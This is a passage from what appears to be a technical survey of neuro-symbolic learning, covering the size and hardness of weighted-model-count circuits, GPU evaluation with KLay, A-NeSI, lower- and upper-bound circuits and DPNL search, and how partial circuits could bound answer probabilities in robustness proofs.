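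That argument counts nodes and relies on no unproved assumption about complexity. Some much broader bounds also need no such assumption. Bryant proved in 1991 that the middle digit of a product of two binary numbers requires an exponentially large OBDD in every variable order. Bova, Capelli and colleagues proved in 2014 that some formulas with short clauses require exponentially large DNNFs, so they have no small d-DNNFs, SDDs or OBDDs either.

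A circuit can also grow because there are many ways to reach an answer. The standard test is to add two numbers written in handwritten digits. In *A-NeSI*, van Krieken, Thanapalasingam and colleagues (2022) count 6 ways for two one-digit numbers to sum to 13 and 64 ways for two two-digit numbers to sum to 135. They say each further digit multiplies the count by ten, so exact inference on fifteen-digit numbers would require enumerating around 10¹⁵ options.

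A circuit for addition does not have to grow exponentially with the number of digits. It can work through the columns from right to left, as in school arithmetic, and keep only the carry. Once the sum is given, each column has two possible incoming carries and ten possible upper digits, and these determine the lower digit. That makes twenty products per column, or 300 for fifteen-digit numbers. If these circuits grow exponentially in practice, the cause is the way a program encodes addition, and a better encoding would avoid it.

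Graph reachability is harder. The task is to find the probability that a route connects two points in a network whose links each exist with some probability. Valentin and colleagues note that the number of paths can grow exponentially. If every link is possible, two points have 16 paths between them in a network of five points, 326 in a network of seven and 109,601 in a network of ten. Computing this probability is #P-complete, and no shortcut like the carry is known for networks in general.

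### Measured sizes and timeouts

*KLay* (Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024) reports the sizes of circuits for several common tasks. Its addition circuits have one output for every possible sum, from 19 for one-digit numbers to 1,999 for three-digit numbers.

| Task | Nodes in the circuit |
|---|---|
| Add two one-digit numbers | 776 |
| Add two two-digit numbers | 12,660 |
| Add two three-digit numbers | 1,015,867 |
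| Check a 4 × 4 Sudoku | 2,408 |
| Find a path on a 4 × 4 grid | 6,610 |
| Find a path on a 12 × 12 map from the game Warcraft | 1,110,234 |

Valentin and colleagues found that DeepProbLog could train on two-digit numbers but did not finish training on three-digit numbers within 24 hours. ProbLog, the probabilistic logic language on which DeepProbLog is based, got further when they measured reasoning without training. It still timed out on addition with seven or more digits and on reachability with seven or more points (seven points have 49 possible links).

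### Estimating the count is also hard

Estimating a WMC instead of computing it exactly is still NP-hard, even if the relative error only has to stay below a chosen limit with high probability. In their 2024 paper on the hardness of neuro-symbolic learning, Maene and colleagues prove that estimating the derivatives of a WMC, which training needs, is also NP-hard under this condition, and that computing them exactly is #P-complete.

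Each derivative is the difference between two WMCs, so any method for computing WMCs can also compute derivatives. For the converse, the proof adds a new concept t to form the formula "φ and t". Its WMC is p(t) · WMC(φ), whose derivative with respect to p(t) is WMC(φ). A fast method for computing derivatives would therefore also be a fast method for computing WMCs.

The obvious way to estimate a WMC is to draw random worlds and count how many obey the rules. For a fixed relative error, the number of draws needed is proportional to 1/WMC(φ). If only one of 2⁴⁰ equally likely worlds obeys the rules, finding it takes about a trillion draws on average. Training can make sampling easier, because a confident network puts most of the probability on a few worlds. When Maene and colleagues trained a network to add four-digit numbers, the sampled gradients became accurate after about 700 steps. In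 the worst case, however, the network must classify nearly all the concepts correctly before sampling works.

They also tried fast approximations without guarantees on 33 formulas that exact solvers handle easily. The task was to adjust the concept probabilities until the formula held with high probability, and no approximation achieved this consistently.

Relative error matters in training because the right answer may start with a tiny probability. A robustness proof usually compares the answer's probability with 0.5, so a small absolute error is enough. Sampling about 38,000 random worlds estimates this probability to within 0.01 with 99.9% confidence, however many concepts there are. But each estimate holds for only one set of concept probabilities, and the images in an ε-ball can produce infinitely many such sets.

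### Running large circuits faster

Even when the compiler finishes, the circuit can be slow to evaluate. Standard software evaluates circuits node by node, which uses little of a graphics processor's capacity. KLay sorts the nodes into layers by their height above the leaves. It merges duplicate nodes and, where a connection skips a layer, adds nodes that pass the value along. The graphics processor can then compute a whole layer at once. For the Warcraft circuit, one forward and backward pass over 128 examples took 1.6 milliseconds, compared with 11.5 seconds for the node-by-node method on an ordinary processor.

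KLay computes the same function as the original circuit, so a proof can use it and could run faster as a result. Every leaf is a probability or its complement, and no value in the circuit is negative. Interval bound propagation (IBP) therefore needs only two evaluations, one with every leaf at the lower end of its interval and one with every leaf at the upper end. KLay should do both in milliseconds for a circuit with a million nodes, although its developers did not test this. The bounds could also be loose, and KLay does not help when the compiler never finishes building the circuit.

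In *REASON*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed a processor for logical and probabilistic reasoning. In simulations it ran neuro-symbolic systems about 12 times faster than a desktop graphics card and about 50 times faster than a small one made for devices such as robots. They also pruned the circuits by removing the connections that contribute least on a set of example inputs, and proved a limit on how much the average log-likelihood can fall. Because this limit applies only to the average, it does not protect against an attacker, who can search for an image on which a removed connection matters. Removing a term from a sum of non-negative numbers cannot increase it, so a pruned circuit still gives a lower bound if nobody readjusts its weights, but it gives no upper bound.

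### Replacing the circuit with a neural network

A-NeSI avoids compilation by training a neural network to predict the answer from the concept probabilities. The training uses randomly drawn concept probabilities instead of images. The program draws a world from these probabilities, applies the rules to get an answer, and trains the network to make that answer more probable. For addition, the network predicts the sum one digit at a time, so it doesn't need a separate output for each possible sum. A-NeSI learned to add fifteen-digit numbers, whereas competing systems had stopped at four.

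Nobody knows how large the network's error is on a particular input. The error depends on the distribution from which the program draws concept probabilities during training, and *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) calls the need to choose this distribution a significant limitation. An attack could push the probabilities into a range that training rarely covered. A verifier could still bound the trained network's outputs, but the certificate would apply to that network, not to the rules, as with the approximate reasoning in CARE.

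A-NeSI also has a simpler mode, which takes the most probable digit for each image and adds the digits with an ordinary program. In this mode the sum is robust whenever the classification of every digit is robust, so a verifier for single networks is enough, without any counting. The proof fails if any digit is not robust.

### A lower and an upper circuit

A compiler that runs out of time has usually explored some of the worlds. Earlier methods built a circuit from the explored worlds that satisfy the formula, which gives a lower bound on the weighted model count (WMC). *Learning from Logical Constraints with Lower- and Upper-Bound Arithmetic Circuits* (Dierckx, Dubray and Nijssen, 2025) also uses the explored worlds that violate the formula. Subtracting the total probability of those worlds from 1 gives an upper bound.

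Their example has the same form as the first driving rule, if its three variables stand for "red light", "no car in front" and "brake". The rule is then "(not red light or brake) and (no car in front or brake)", and the probabilities are 0.99, 0.5 and 0.65. The search proceeds as follows:

1. Suppose there is a red light. The rule holds if the vehicle brakes and fails if it does not.
2. Suppose there is no red light and no car in front. The rule holds.
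3. The search stops before it reaches the last case, a car in front but no red light.

The two circuits compute

lower = red · brake + (1 − red) · no car = 0.6485
upper = 1 − red · (1 − brake) = 0.6535

and the exact value is 0.65175. The gap of 0.005 is the probability of the unexplored case, 0.01 · 0.5.

Even with such a small gap, training on the lower circuit alone can move the probability of the red light in the wrong direction. The lower circuit's derivative with respect to this probability is 0.15, while the true derivative is −0.175. The average derivative over both circuits is −0.1, which has the right sign.

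Dierckx and colleagues tested the method by learning the parameters of three Bayesian networks. On one network, with five seconds of compilation per query, the average error was 0.017 with both circuits and 0.054 with the lower circuit alone. Training only on queries the compiler could finish within ten minutes gave an error of 0.044. On another network, the lower circuit alone did better. In their own summary on AIhub, *Learning from logical constraints with lower- and upper-bound arithmetic circuits* (2026), the team lists loose bounds among the limitations and says tight bounds can take a long time to produce for complex formulas.

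### DPNL searches without compiling

DPNL, a method by Valentin and colleagues, computes the probability of an answer without building a circuit. It works with partial assignments, which fix the values of some concepts and leave the others open. For each partial assignment, a program called an oracle reports that every completion leads to the answer, that none does, or that neither could be established. In the first two cases, the probability of the answer given that assignment is 1 or 0. In the third, DPNL picks an open concept, tries each of its values, and adds up the results, weighting each by the probability of that value.

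Valentin and colleagues prove that DPNL always finishes with the exact probability if the oracle's definite verdicts are correct and it reaches one whenever all concepts have values. A weak oracle only makes the search longer. The simplest kind runs the rules as a program and returns no verdict if the program needs a concept that has no value yet. A stronger kind uses a SAT solver. For reachability, an oracle can check whether the links known to exist already form a route, and whether there would be no route even if every undecided link existed.

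ApproxDPNL stops the search early. It keeps a lower and an upper bound on the answer and updates them with each verdict, much as the algorithm of Boetius and colleagues does with boxes of inputs. In the original driving example, with a probability of 0.7 for braking, the search could go like this:

| Partial assignment | Probability | Verdict | Bounds on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.7 | Accept | 0.7 to 1 |
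| Accelerate, red light | 0.18 | Reject | 0.7 to 0.82 |
| Accelerate, no red light, car in front | 0.096 | Reject | 0.7 to 0.724 |
| Accelerate, no red light, no car in front | 0.024 | Accept | 0.724 |

The first verdict already shows that the answer exceeds 0.5.

On the reachability task, ProbLog was faster than DPNL for networks of up to five points. With seven or more points, only DPNL finished, and only when its oracle used a solver or was written for the task. The next table shows how accurately trained systems added two numbers. ApproxDPNL had a time limit for each example, and the A-NeSI column shows the best of three variants.

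| Digits per number | DPNL, exact | ApproxDPNL | DeepProbLog | A-NeSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.0% | 91.2% | 91.0% | 89.5% |
| 3 | 87.4% | 86.4% | Timeout | 78.0% |
| 4 | 83.2% | 82.7% | Timeout | 65.8% |
| 8 | Timeout | 72.3% | Timeout | 70.2% |

The comparison with A-NeSI depends on the amount of training. A-NeSI reached 92.6% on four digits in its developers' own tests, which used many more passes over the data. At eight digits, A-NeSI was also more than 50 times faster per example than ApproxDPNL, whose accuracy varied widely between runs. In another comparison, on identifying plants from their leaves, DPNL reached 81% and DeepProbLog 43%. This difference is hard to interpret because both systems compute exact probabilities, so the quality of the inference cannot explain it.

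Exact DPNL took 0.03 seconds per example for two digits, 0.48 for three and 6.1 for four. It avoids the memory that a full circuit takes, but as described it does not store solved subproblems, so it repeats the same work for every combination of digits that leaves the same carry. A circuit that tracks the carry would share that work, so it would grow by only twenty products per digit.

### From a partial search to a robustness proof

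Dierckx and colleagues use their circuits for training, and ApproxDPNL bounds the answer for one image at a time. Both methods could also support robustness proofs, but this is an inference from their work, and neither group has published such a result.

Let φ be the rules. Let φ_L be true in exactly the worlds that the search has accepted, and φ_U in all the worlds that it has not rejected. Then φ_L implies φ, and φ implies φ_U. No world has a negative weight, so for every choice of concept probabilities p,

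WMC(φ_L; p) ≤ WMC(φ; p) ≤ WMC(φ_U; p).

The search accepts and rejects worlds by the rules alone, so its verdicts remain correct when the probabilities change. Every image x′ in the ε-ball produces some set of probabilities p(x′), and therefore

min WMC(φ_L; p(x′)) ≤ min WMC(φ; p(x′)) and max WMC(φ; p(x′)) ≤ max WMC(φ_U; p(x′)),

where each minimum and maximum is over the ball. A verifier can connect the networks to the two smaller circuits and bound them in the usual way, and the results also bound the true answer.

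Consider the rule from Dierckx and colleagues' example, with the same unexplored case. Suppose that over the ball, the probability of a red light is between 0.9 and 0.98, the probability of no car in front is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the probability of braking is between 0.6 and 0.7.

| Calculation | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Full rule, all corners | 0.603 | 0.718 |
| Partial circuits, all corners | 0.580 | 0.730 |
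| Partial circuits, IBP | 0.548 | 0.730 |

All three lower bounds exceed 0.5, so even IBP on the partial circuits proves robustness. Now suppose the image shows no red light, and the probability of a red light lies between 0.02 and 0.1. The true minimum rises to 0.744, but the lower circuit guarantees only 0.404, because the unexplored case, a car in front without a red light, can have a probability of up to 0.588. The verifier must then return "unknown" or continue the search, so a partial circuit that is sufficient to prove robustness for one image may not be sufficient for another.

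A program that used ApproxDPNL this way would have to record the accepted and rejected assignments as well as the two bounds. In the driving example, the single accepted assignment "brake" is enough for a proof if the probability of braking stays above 0.5 throughout the ball.

Proving robustness for a system with many answers requires the lower circuit for the right answer and the upper circuits for the other answers, unless the right answer's lower bound already exceeds 0.5. Methods that keep only the most probable explanations, as Scallop does in its approximate mode, provide a lower circuit φ_L if the set of explanations is fixed in advance, but no upper circuit φ_U. They could therefore prove that an answer's probability stays above 0.5, but not that it stays below 0.5.

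An approximation that is not guaranteed to be either a lower or an upper bound cannot be used in a robustness proof. Even if A-NeSI's network returned at least 0.6 for every image in the ball, the true probability could be 0.4 for one of them, unless someone had proved a bound on the network's error for all the concept probabilities involved. A common fuzzy approximation treats the clauses of a formula as independent, which can overestimate or underestimate the true probability. It gives 0.509 instead of 0.475 for "(a or b) and (not b or c)" in the earlier example, and 0.5625 instead of 0.625 for "(a or b) and (a or c)" when every probability is 0.5.

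Partial circuits work best when the network is confident, because a few partial assignments then hold most of the probability. If twenty concepts each have a probability of 0.5 and the oracle can decide a case only when all of them have values, all worlds are equally probable, and the oracle must decide more than 500,000 of them to account for half of the probability.
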